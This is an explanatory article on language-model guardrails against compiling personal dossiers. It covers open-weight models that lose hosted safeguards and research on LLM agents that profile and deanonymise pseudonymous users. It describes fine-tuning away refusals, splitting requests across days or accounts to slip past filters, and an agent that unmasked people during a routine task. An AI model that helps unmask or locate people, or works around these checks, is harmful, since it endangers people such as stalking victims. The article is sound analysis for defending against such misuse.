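# Guardrails against compiling personal information with language models, and their removal from open-weight models

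## What a personal dossier is and where a model's guardrails sit

A personal dossier is a profile of one identifiable person, assembled from several sources. It may cover the person's address, work, family, beliefs and movements. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of the assembling. The companies that run these models try to keep people from using them for harm with guardrails, which are protective measures that the developer trains into a model or places around it.

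Dana Whitlock is an invented physiotherapist. Her clinic's staff page gives her name and photograph. A running app shows, under a nickname, the loop she runs most mornings, along with runs from years ago. A school newsletter thanks her for helping at her son's sports day. An old planning notice gives her name and the address of a flat she has since left. A stranger who read only one of these pages would learn nothing they could use against her, but someone who compared all four could notice that the oldest runs begin at the old flat, which ties the nickname to Dana. That reader would then know where she works, where her son goes to school, and where she runs alone at seven in the morning. If she moved to get away from somebody, that person could use the profile to find her again.

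The planning notice connects the other three pages, though it looks like the least useful of the four. The harm comes from connecting them. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is a safety document for a product that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds. In its privacy section, OpenAI acknowledged that facts that reveal little about a person one by one may together give an unexpectedly full view of a life. The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls this process aggregation. According to the definition reproduced in the Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a piece of information here or there "is not very telling", but the pieces together begin to form a portrait.

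Real cases resemble Dana's. *Brokering Safety*, by Sharma, Kadri and Adler, describes Ella, whose former boyfriend attacked her with a weapon and nearly killed her. She moved to another city and changed her name, phone number and career, but he kept finding her. The article blames data brokers, companies that gather personal information from public records and private sources and sell the resulting profiles, often for a few dollars. Ella was not sure how he had traced her parents, but her name kept reappearing on people-search sites no matter how often she had it removed. Most of the dispute over dossiers is about who holds them and why. The article acknowledges that journalists, police and people looking for lost relatives also use brokers' data.

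Personal information is any information about an identifiable person, whether or not it is secret. *The Digital Person* (Solove, 2004) defines a dossier as "a collection of detailed data about an individual", which does not specify how the data is used. Doxxing means finding or publishing someone's identifying or contact details without consent, usually to expose them to harm. Deanonymisation means linking a pseudonymous account or a redacted text to a real person or to another account, such as connecting Dana's running nickname to her name.

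Solove also observed that the traditional legal picture of a privacy violation has an invader, a victim and a direct injury, whereas many people often build up a dossier in many steps, each "relatively small and innocuous". A court may therefore find no single act that caused the injury. A guardrail that checks one request at a time has much the same difficulty.

### Practical obscurity

For most of history, people like Dana were protected by the work it took to search for information about them. Her four pages would have been four pieces of paper in four buildings. Lawyers call this protection "practical obscurity". The Society of American Archivists traces the term to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), where the justices adopted it from the government's argument.

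The case began when a CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group asked the FBI for the rap sheet of Charles Medico. A state crime commission had described his family's company as dominated by organised crime figures. A rap sheet summarises a person's arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonment, and the FBI kept them on more than 24 million people. The requesters wanted only matters of public record. They argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in the summary because every event on it had already become public somewhere. An appeals court had called such an interest minimal at best.

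The Supreme Court disagreed. It saw "a vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations might turn up and a single computerised summary. It reasoned that if the separate items had been freely available, nobody would have needed a freedom-of-information request to get them, and the government would have had no reason to spend money compiling them. The justices added that computers can keep what people would otherwise have forgotten long before the subject turned 80, the age at which the FBI normally discarded a rap sheet. They also cited an earlier case about disciplinary summaries at the Air Force Academy, in which removing the cadets' names did not guarantee their privacy, because former colleagues might still recognise a cadet from the remaining details.

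The ruling is legally narrower than the idea it made famous. It settled what a federal agency must release under one statute, and it does not stop a private person or company from collecting records courthouse by courthouse. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case, points to the ruling's far-reaching effects and notes that the individual incidents on Medico's rap sheet were public at county level. The complaint has some force, since making records harder to gather slows a reporter looking into a defence contractor as much as it slows a stalker.

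Scholars later carried the idea over to the internet. Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, proposed that information is obscure online if it lacks one or more of four things that a stranger needs in order to find or understand it:

- search visibility, meaning that a search engine can find it;
- unprotected access, meaning that no password or privacy setting stands in the way;
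- identification, meaning that the page ties the information to a person;
- clarity, meaning that an outsider can make sense of it.

Dana's running route lacks identification because it is posted under a nickname. The school newsletter lacks search visibility if it is posted where search engines don't reach. On this account, obscurity is a matter of degree, and a page can become less obscure without being edited, either because a search engine improves or because a more patient reader works out who a nickname belongs to. A language model connected to a search tool can work this out too.

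Obscurity has only ever protected personal information by making it harder to find. An essay published by Stanford CIS (2013), a law-school research centre, argues that competent and determined searchers can always find a way, while great effort deters less committed people. The effort required has been falling for decades. Tracking someone once meant hiring an investigator, obtaining a court order or waiting for public records to update, as Sharma, Kadri and Adler note. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, compares a paper record in a filing cabinet with a broker's online listing. To get the paper record, a searcher has to know roughly where the person lives, visit a government office and perhaps wait, whereas finding the listing takes only a name and perhaps an approximate age.

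Language models lower the price further, including for material that brokers had not already packaged. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) describe practical obscurity as the assumption that unmasking pseudonymous people is possible but too expensive to do broadly, and they conclude from their experiments that this assumption no longer holds. In their account, a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues, but models have made following them cheap. If low cost is the problem, a guardrail helps to the extent that it raises the cost, even if the work remains possible.

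### Weights, servers and downloaded copies

How much a guardrail can do depends on where the model runs. A language model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights. To produce text, a computer turns the user's words into numbers, combines them with the weights in billions of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces the output the developer wants. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The same weights store what the model has learned about geography and about declining to give out home addresses.

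A model's weights are stored in a file, which is not always enormous. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of the two models has 20.9 billion weights, takes up 12.8 GiB and runs on a machine with as little as 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. The larger one has 116.8 billion weights and fits on a single 80 GB data-centre graphics processor.

Most people use a language model through a website or an app, which sends their text to the provider's servers, where the model runs. The provider can check the request before the model processes it, check the answer before the user reads it, and close the user's account. When someone runs a downloaded copy on their own machine, the request never leaves that machine, and the developer does not learn of it.

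An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. People often call these models open source, but as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most come without the training data and training pipeline, so "open-weight" is more accurate. There are also intermediate arrangements. For example, a company that rents out an open-weight model from its own servers is in the provider's position towards its customers.

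*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that set downloadable weights apart: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, the inability to withdraw access, and the inability to monitor or moderate use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem of withdrawal with two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing the file, but existing copies would still work.

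The same properties also have benefits, some of them for privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own premises does not have to send patient records to a technology company. Outside researchers can inspect the weights and test a developer's claims about them, and speakers of languages that the big providers neglect can adapt a model to their needs. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most advanced open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. That is somewhat reassuring for harms that require the best models, but less so for tasks that a smaller model can manage.

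### Four layers of safeguard

Providers usually combine safeguards at several stages so that the failure of one does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this approach defence-in-depth.

OpenAI's deep research product has several layers of guardrails. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for sensitive details about private people, such as where someone lives, even when those details are already online. It also added a blocklist outside the model, monitors use for abuse, and prevents the model from navigating to arbitrary web addresses. OpenAI introduced the navigation restriction to stop attackers from extracting a user's own data, not to protect the people users look up, but it shows how much control a provider has over a search tool it operates.

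The table sorts safeguards of these kinds by where they run.

| Safeguard | What it does | Where it runs | Does it survive download? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline certain requests | In the weights | Yes, but the holder can alter it |
| Filters | Separate programs, often other models, check requests or outputs and can block them | On the provider's servers, around the model | No; the holder can switch off any filter that comes with the model |
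| Limits on search tools | Restrict what the model can look up and open | In the provider's search and browsing software | No; the holder chooses the tools |
| Account enforcement | The provider monitors use and bans people who break its rules | On the provider's servers and in its account records | No; there is no account |

Three of the four safeguards are part of the hosted service, so a downloaded copy of the model doesn't include them. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues think is well worth doing, but they describe such filters as trivial for the holder to disable. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to use a browsing tool and published basic software for connecting one. A downloaded copy keeps its skill at searching, but whoever runs it decides what it may search. OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that some businesses will have to add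 their own safeguards to replicate the protections in its hosted products. A conscientious business may well do so, but a stalker has no reason to.

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so a freshly downloaded model will often decline the same requests as a hosted one. But whoever has the weights can change them again. OpenAI acknowledged in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. People call a model "uncensored" if somebody has altered or built it so that it rarely refuses, regardless of how capable it is.

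Losing the account layer also makes it harder to respond after the harm is done. If someone compiles a dossier through a hosted service, the provider may hold a record of the requests, which can support a ban or a police inquiry. The provider has no such record when someone uses a local copy. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

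Two questions remain, and each relies on a different kind of evidence. The first is whether the safeguards work when a provider has all four in place. The second is what still protects a person like Dana from someone who wants to find her and is running a copy of the model with none of these safeguards.

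## How a language model assembles a profile of a person

Assembling a dossier involves copying facts from pages, inferring facts the pages only imply, and deciding which pages are about the same person. Researchers have tested language models on all three tasks. The models are most reliable at copying facts and least reliable at matching pages to the right person.

### Copying facts from a page

Older harvesting programs look for fixed patterns, such as an @ sign with text on either side. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) compared tools of this kind with ten language models in *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*. On 100 web profiles of invented people, OpenAI's GPT-4 extracted every email address and 98% of the phone numbers. A pattern-matching program also extracted every email address, but it found only 36% of the phone numbers and almost none of the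 occupations, which have no fixed format.

Real pages are harder for the older tools because some people disguise their details. Liu and colleagues collected the pages of 100 professors at four American universities. About a third of the professors had spelled out the symbols in their email address as words so that a harvester would miss it, and GPT-4 read 97% of those addresses correctly. Five had replaced part of the address with a placeholder for their own name, and GPT-4 worked out four of these. A human correspondent could also work out the addresses, since the disguises only worked against software that couldn't interpret them.

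The models made more mistakes with work histories, and small models did worse than large ones. Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, extracted 65% of the email addresses and 95% of the phone numbers from the invented profiles. All ten models date from around 2023, and current models are much stronger.

### Inferring facts that nobody stated

Liu's models worked from pages that stated the facts outright. People who post under a nickname usually state much less, but their posts still contain clues. Later researchers credit Robin Staab and colleagues with discovering that language models can exploit these clues. According to Lermen and colleagues, *Beyond Memorization*, which Staab's group published in 2024, showed that models can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary text with high accuracy. A model can do this without having seen the person's data in training, because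 it works from clues in the text it is given.

In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) turned this ability into a system called AutoProfiler. Its four agents are language models that can choose their next step and use software tools. The researchers modelled the agents' roles on how police profile unknown offenders. One agent plans the work, one collects a user's public posts, one extracts personal details from them, and one merges the details into a growing profile and resolves contradictions. The cycle repeats until no posts are left.

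In an example the researchers based on real posts, a Reddit user says in a thread about cars that a small two-seater wouldn't suit someone who is 6'5". In another thread, the user consoles a stranger and mentions losing their own father young. The user wasn't trying to share personal information in either thread, but AutoProfiler adds both the height and the loss to the profile.

The team ran AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments over five months. It inferred an average of 86 attributes per user. Fewer than 5% of the users had ever given an explicit identifier. More than half of the attributes were sensitive facts that do little to identify anyone, such as health problems, debts and family trouble. Users who revealed many such facts tended to be more careful about details that could identify them, which suggests many were relying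 on their pseudonym to keep those facts from being linked to them.

Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the inferred attributes by hand. They agreed with every attribute that AutoProfiler had given one of its top two confidence scores, and those made up 98% of the total. But the researchers didn't know who the users were, so they could only judge whether an inference followed from the posts, not whether the posts were true.

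A more informative test used tweets by academics and doctoral students whose identities were known. The team masked names, places and organisations in the tweets, ran AutoProfiler, and compared the results with the account owners' homepages. AutoProfiler got between 83% and 91% of the attributes right, depending on the underlying model. On a benchmark of invented users, AutoProfiler running on GPT-4 got occupations right 95% of the time, compared with 74% for Staab's simpler method with the same model. Profiling one Twitter user took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59, while the researchers needed roughly an hour to do it themselves.

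Du and colleagues left automatic deanonymisation out of the system for ethical reasons, but they tried it by hand on the ten Reddit users whose profiles looked most identifying. Searching the professional networking site LinkedIn for the inferred attributes left between one and five matching profiles for each user, compared with hundreds when they used attributes from a commercial extraction tool. One user's location, occupation, education and gender matched a single profile, though nobody confirmed that it belonged to the right person. In a separate sample, people who posted less were harder to find: users with more than 800 comments matched about 10 LinkedIn profiles on average, while those with fewer than 300 matched about 88.

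### From clues to a name

Narrowing a search to five people by hand is slow when there are thousands of accounts to identify. Lermen and colleagues automated the matching in four stages.

1. **Extract.** A model reads what an account has posted and summarises the clues, such as a city, a trade or an unusual hobby.
2. **Search.** Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Comparing the numbers quickly picks out the candidates who most resemble the target.
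3. **Reason.** A model reads the shortlist closely and chooses the best match, or none.
4. **Calibrate.** Each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the attacker discards those that fall below a chosen threshold.

Suppose that Dana Whitlock also uses her running nickname on a forum, where she has mentioned treating sports injuries, having a son at primary school and leaving a flat near a canal. The extraction stage would reduce years of chat to those few facts. The search stage would pick out the physiotherapists from thousands of named people. The reasoning stage would look among them for one with a child of the right age and a former address by a canal. If two people fitted equally well, a well-calibrated system would give both a low confidence score.

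The design follows an attack that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov published in 2008. Netflix had released its customers' film ratings without names, and the two researchers matched some of the records to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method needed data already organized into columns of films, star ratings and dates, whereas a language model can turn ordinary prose into similarly structured data.

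The search stage is unreliable by itself. In one of the team's tests on Reddit accounts, the candidate with the most similar embedding was the correct match only about 60% of the time, while a shortlist of candidates included it more than 80% of the time. High similarity was also weak evidence that the target had any match. The two later stages are meant to fix these problems.

Agents can also do this kind of matching without a purpose-built pipeline. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack with agents that had only general instructions to compare films, ratings and dates. The agents had to pick one customer out of 1,000 from a few ratings that the researchers had blurred. Given only two ratings, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and one running on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, compared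 with 56.0% for the original method. With eight ratings, all of them succeeded at least 97% of the time. The agents' main advantage was that they didn't need a specially designed matching formula.

The same researchers also used the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 with numbers in place of names. They chose 40 histories in which the same places, jobs or interests kept coming up, and gave them to an agent with web access. The agent proposed ten identities that the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. Deanonymisation can produce much of a dossier in one step because, as Ko and colleagues point out, attaching a name to a history makes every search in it about illness, debt or a family crisis part of that person's biography.

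### How often the identifications are right

Such a system can be measured by its precision, the share of the names it gives that are correct, and its recall, the share of findable people it names correctly. A system that names only one person in a thousand, but does so correctly, has perfect precision and almost no recall.

In their first experiment, Lermen and colleagues had an agent with web search handle the whole task of identifying people from their posts. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and account handles, and asked the agent who the person was. It correctly named 226 of the 338, a recall of 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, giving a precision of 90%, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

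Results on Reddit were weaker. The agent identified 13 of 25 academics and got 5 wrong. Among 36 people on a forum about software careers, it identified 9 and got 1 wrong. Many in the second group had discussed their work in general terms, and little distinguished one software engineer from another once the researchers removed the direct identifiers.

The team also tested the agent on people who had not revealed their identities, using partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers judged 9 of the names to be right, though nobody has confirmed them, and noticed that the transcripts contradicted the other 2. In the remaining 22 cases, the agent refused or gave no answer.

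The four-stage system allowed a much larger test in the opposite direction, starting with a known person's LinkedIn profile and looking for their Hacker News account, as someone pursuing a particular victim might. The test used 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 candidate Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99% of the named matches were correct, an adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1% of the matching accounts, embedding search alone found 4.4%, and the full system found 45.1%. The paper's separate analysis of pool size gives 33.0% for the full system with the same pool and precision, so it is safer to say that the system found between about a third and a half.

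A larger pool of candidates gives people only modestly more protection. At 90% precision, the system found 68.3% of its targets among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. The researchers extrapolate that it would find about 45% among a million, though they have not tested a pool of that size.

All these tests are hard to score because researchers need to know the right answer, and they can't confirm the identity of people who hide it well. Lermen's team got around this in two ways. They took people who had openly linked their accounts and removed the links. They also split individual Reddit users' histories in two, by topic or by date, to see whether the system could match the halves.

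Both methods probably make recall look higher than it would be in practice. People who link their accounts aren't trying to hide, and they may leave more clues in their posts than people who are. Two halves of one account are also more alike than a main account and a second one the owner deliberately keeps separate. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to the real world, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about ordinary people. For ethical reasons, they did not test this argument on Hacker News or Reddit users who were really hiding.

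People are much easier to identify when they have revealed more about themselves. In a test that split each Reddit user's film discussions into two accounts, the system found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, at 90% precision. An occasional poster like Dana is much safer than someone who has posted on the same forum daily for a decade.

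In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) handled the missing answers differently, by starting with 822 real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. They had a model write a fictional interview with each person, based on public facts about them. They then removed the direct identifiers and tested whether fifteen combinations of models and settings could identify the people. The best five named 47% to 48% of them. Two of those five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

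Even the most successful agent's searches returned the right name for only 53% of the interviews. When the right name did appear in the search results, the agents gave the correct answer 91% of the time. Without web access, three open-weight models still identified between 15% and 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. Wen and Li warn against treating any of these percentages as the risk to the general public, because everyone in the sample had put information about themselves online.

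Comparing percentages from different papers does not show which system is best. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigations that use public sources, finds that the field lacks the standard tests needed for such a comparison.

### When most targets have no match

Every target in the 987-profile test had a matching account. In practice, many targets will have no match, because they may never have joined the forum or may have posted nothing useful there. A system that sometimes names somebody anyway will then make mistakes that could not show up in the test.

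Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

precision = (π × T) ÷ (π × T + π × W + (1 − π) × F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match to find. For those targets, the true-match rate T, or recall, is how often the system names the right person, and the wrong-match rate W is how often it names the wrong one. The false-alarm rate F is how often the system names anyone for a target who has no match.

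Suppose, for illustration, that T is 45% and that W and F are both 1%. An attacker runs the system on 10,000 targets, half of whom have a match. Of the 5,000 with a match, the system names 2,250 correctly and 50 wrongly. Of the 5,000 without one, it wrongly names another 50. So 2,250 of the 2,350 names it gives are correct, a precision of about 96%.

Now suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 targets have a match. The system names 45 of those 100 correctly and 1 wrongly, and it also names a match for 99 of the 9,900 targets who have none. Only 45 of its 145 answers are right, so its precision has dropped to about 31%, although the system has not changed.

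| 10,000 targets | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half have a match | 2,250 | 100 | About 96% |
| One in a hundred has a match | 45 | 100 | About 31% |
| One in a hundred has a match, stricter threshold | 30 | 10 | 75% |

The last row shows what happens if the attacker raises the confidence threshold. This discards doubtful matches, including some correct ones, so precision rises and recall falls. If the higher threshold lowers T to 30% and W and F to 0.1%, the attacker loses 15 correct names and 90 wrong ones.

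Lermen's team estimates that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the system could keep 90% precision and still find about 9% of the people who had one. This estimate is fragile because it requires a false-alarm rate of no more than about one in a million. The test included about 5,000 accounts without a match, so a single false alarm would have meant a rate of one in 5,000. The estimate holds only if there were no false alarms above the threshold, and a sample of that size can't distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in several thousand.

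There is better evidence that models' confidence ratings help separate their right guesses from their wrong ones. For the six strongest setups with web search in *AgentDoxx*, between 18% and 45% of all the names proposed were right. Among the names given with high confidence, between 89% and 97% were right. An attacker can apply this filter with little extra work, since the model supplies the confidence rating along with the name. It doesn't work for every model, though. One version of Google's Gemini was right only 44% of the time when it rated its confidence as high, and 97% when it rated it as very high.

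The wrong names usually belong to real people. When the right name was in the search results but the agent chose a different answer, it named a specific other person 82% of the time. The consequences depend on who is using the agent. A fraudster who sends a thousand personalised emails loses almost nothing if a hundred go to the wrong people, so he has little reason to set a strict threshold for accepting a match. If someone sets out to punish an anonymous critic, the person wrongly named may receive threats without knowing why.

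### Ordinary abilities

All four stages rely on skills that models also use for ordinary work. A model can summarise a stranger's posts in the same way it summarises a customer's complaints. Online shops use embeddings to find products similar to the one a buyer is looking at. Recruiters ask models to compare a shortlist of applicants with a job description, and ranking answers by confidence is useful in almost any research task. This is why Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting misuse. Their system divides the attack into summarising, searching and ranking, and each step looks harmless on its own.

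Sometimes there is no harmful request to detect. Ko and colleagues tested agents by giving them one dataset with the names removed and another that overlapped with it. In some tests, the user asked only for a routine analysis and didn't mention identifying anyone. An agent running on Claude 4.5 still linked the records to the correct named person in 16 of 20 such cases, because comparing the two datasets was a natural way to do the task. A developer could not train this ability out of a model without also making it worse at comparing documents.

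## How providers train models to refuse and screen requests about people

Providers can't remove the skills a model uses to compile a dossier without making it much less useful for ordinary work, so they try to control how people use those skills. They start with written rules. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a service, and the provider can close the accounts of people who break it. A model specification describes how the model should respond to requests and guides the model's training.

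### What the written rules forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (current text dated 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*) bans unmasking or locating pseudonymous people, and compiling dossiers on anyone, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". A separate clause bans tracking people's movements, online activities or associations without their consent, whatever the user's motive, even if the user only analyses data that somebody collected earlier. It is unclear whether the policy bans compiling Dana Whitlock's four pages out of curiosity, because the dossier clause depends on motive and the policy doesn't define when looking a person up becomes surveilling them.

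Anthropic also bans building profiles for sale without the subjects' knowledge and consent, but only "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". Read literally, the ban applies only when the profiles further some other prohibited use, so it is unclear whether selling them is enough by itself. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) gives more concrete examples of banned uses, including compiling personal information into profiles based on people's protected attributes.

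OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from aggregating, monitoring, profiling or distributing people's private or sensitive information without their permission. Customers also may not profile people from their behaviour or traits to infer sensitive attributes, which is much of what AutoProfiler did with Reddit users in the experiments by Du and colleagues. On paper the permission requirement is stricter than Anthropic's dossier clause, since it applies even to well-meaning users. But it covers only private or sensitive information, and every fact about Dana is on a public page. OpenAI doesn't explain in the policy whether combining public facts makes them private.

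OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains instructions for the models themselves. OpenAI tells them not to respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is online somewhere. Neither a user nor a business building on the model can switch this rule off. What counts as private depends partly on context, which OpenAI illustrates with examples:

- The model should give out the office phone number of Toronto's mayor, but not her personal mobile number.
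- It should list estate agents in a Texas town with their contact details.
- If a user wants the emails, home addresses, social security numbers and credit card details of everyone at a company called Acme, it should decline to share the private items and suggest another way to approach the company.

In each example, OpenAI marks a blanket refusal as a violation too.

The Acme example comes closest to a dossier. In the reply that OpenAI prohibits, the model plans to collect staff names from LinkedIn, guess email addresses and test which ones bounce, and look up homes on a property map. But the credit card numbers make it an easy case. None of the examples under the privacy rule involves a user who wants only harmless-looking facts that together show where a private person will be at seven in the morning. OpenAI has revised the document since that October 2025 version. Its *Model Release Notes*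 for the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions list no change to the privacy rule, although both mention unspecified small edits.

Google's rules are more general. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans violating other people's privacy, for example by using personal data without legally required consent, and tracking or monitoring people without their consent. An earlier version also banned "generating personally identifying information for distribution or other harms", a phrase the 2024 policy omits. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google described the rewrite as a simplification that introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement, so the general privacy clause presumably still covers this.

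Google's separate *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list, under six headings, the kinds of output that the chatbot should avoid, from child safety to sexually explicit material. None of the headings covers home addresses or profiles of people, but Gemini may still be trained to refuse requests for them. When Sherman asked it for someone's home address, it refused and cited personal privacy.

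Meta's *Use policy* for Llama 3, which people can download, prohibits collecting or inferring sensitive or private information about people without the legally required rights and consents. The licence for Llama 4, another downloadable model, has similar wording in AboutCode's copy. Such a rule protects people only as far as local law does, so where companies may legally sell home addresses, a user could argue that the licence allows compiling them.

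Providers apply separate rules to government uses. OpenAI must review and approve law enforcement, intelligence and national security uses. Anthropic bans predictive policing and monitoring in police investigations, but its contracts with some government customers may adjust its restrictions to fit an agency's mission and legal powers. OpenAI's usage policies refer to prohibitions on "mass domestic surveillance", which may not cover people who live outside the customer's country, while its Model Spec rules out helping with mass surveillance of any kind.

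### How refusal training works

A written rule affects a model's behaviour only after the developer trains the model to follow it. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that many developers use training with human feedback to make their models less likely to produce what their policies forbid. For Llama 2, for example, Meta aimed this training at crime, hateful and harmful content, and unqualified advice, which the model's licence also restricted. Meta's examples of these risks included terrorism, theft and eating disorders, but not invasions of privacy. OpenAI does train its models to protect privacy, and not only in its deep research product. In *Privacy designed with intelligence*, it describes fine-tuning its models to reject requests for private or sensitive information.

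Refusal training usually begins with example requests. Some are improper, such as a request for an ex-girlfriend's new address, while others are similar but harmless, such as a request for the address of a dental surgery. People, or another model working from written rules, write a good response to each request. The developer then fine-tunes the model on these pairs, which makes it more likely to refuse improper requests and answer harmless ones.

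Next, the model generates several responses to the same request, and reviewers pick the better of two. For the Acme request, they might prefer a reply that withholds the home addresses and suggests contacting the company's partnerships team over a reply that only apologises. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a separate program that gives each response a score. A common method assumes that the chance of a reviewer preferring response A to response B is

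P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the reviewers' actual choices as closely as possible.

The language model then answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually penalize the language model for moving too far from its earlier version, because it can otherwise drift towards strange text that scores well.

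Training a model to refuse one request tends to make it refuse similar ones, because similar requests produce similar activity inside the model. It can therefore often handle requests that nobody wrote in advance, without a list of banned sentences. Refusal training can protect Dana, for example, even though Dana is in none of the training examples.

Generalisation also leads models to refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones. If the training examples include many refusals about home addresses and few harmless requests for an address, the model may refuse to help someone find a dentist. If nearly all the improper examples ask openly for an address, the model may not recognise the danger in a request for someone's usual running route. Developers therefore need examples of acceptable and unacceptable requests that are hard to tell apart, but even these may not cover a new kind of misuse.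 OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its released models do not yet fully follow it.

A model can also refuse one part of a request and help with the rest. OpenAI's September 2025 release notes describe a change in refusal style to "safe completion", intended to make responses near the limits more helpful. Partial help can still direct a user to the information the model withheld. After ChatGPT and Gemini declined to give Sherman an address, he asked where else he could find one, and both described property records, court filings and people-search companies. Gemini named several of the companies immediately, while ChatGPT named them only after a further question.

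In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI wrote that its model should never give detailed instructions for violating personal privacy. Whether a list of public sources counts is debatable, since a librarian might give much the same answer. Sherman's questions also named nobody, so the answers are weak evidence of how the chatbots would respond to someone looking for a particular person. Sherman cites a Futurism report that another chatbot, Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI, supplied private people's current home addresses when given little more than their names.

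### One request from start to finish

Suppose a man types into a chatbot with web search, "Find out where Dana Whitlock the physiotherapist lives now and when she's usually out." Services run different checks in different orders, but his request might go through the following stages.

An input filter scores a message for signs of misuse before the model answers it, and the provider blocks or flags anything above a chosen score. The score is based on the man's message and perhaps the earlier conversation. His message would probably score high because it combines a home address with the hours when the occupant is out. If he had asked only for the clinic where a physiotherapist called Dana Whitlock works, the filter would have found no signs of misuse.

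The model has more context, including any files the man has uploaded and any instructions from the business that built the app, but it can't check who he is. OpenAI points out in the Model Spec that when a business builds on its models, the model cannot tell whether there is a user separate from the business. If refusal training has worked, the model declines the request at this stage.

If the model goes ahead, it sends queries to a search tool. The tool may receive only a name and an occupation, without the conversation that explains the request. A provider can block certain sites or queries at this point. The results may contain more than the man asked for. A search for Dana's workplace could return the newsletter that reveals where her son goes to school, and the model then has to decide what to leave out.

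An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. It can recognise a street address or a phone number, and if it also has the original request, it may be able to identify the address as somebody's home. A sentence such as "she usually runs by the canal at seven" is harder to catch because it has no fixed format and would be harmless in an article about a running club.

Account review happens later and can cover many conversations. If the man had asked about the clinic on Monday, the running app on Wednesday and the school on Friday, a reviewer might connect requests that looked innocent when the filters checked each one. Google combines automated systems with human review, according to its help page on the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. It notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict their entire Google account after repeated ones. Anthropic may warn users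 or slow, limit, suspend or end their access.

The reviewer can't see what the man did on another company's chatbot, and may reach the case after the man has used the answer. He could also spread the work over several accounts, which Anthropic prohibits. Account review is better suited to long-running operations, such as the surveillance projects Anthropic reports disrupting in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

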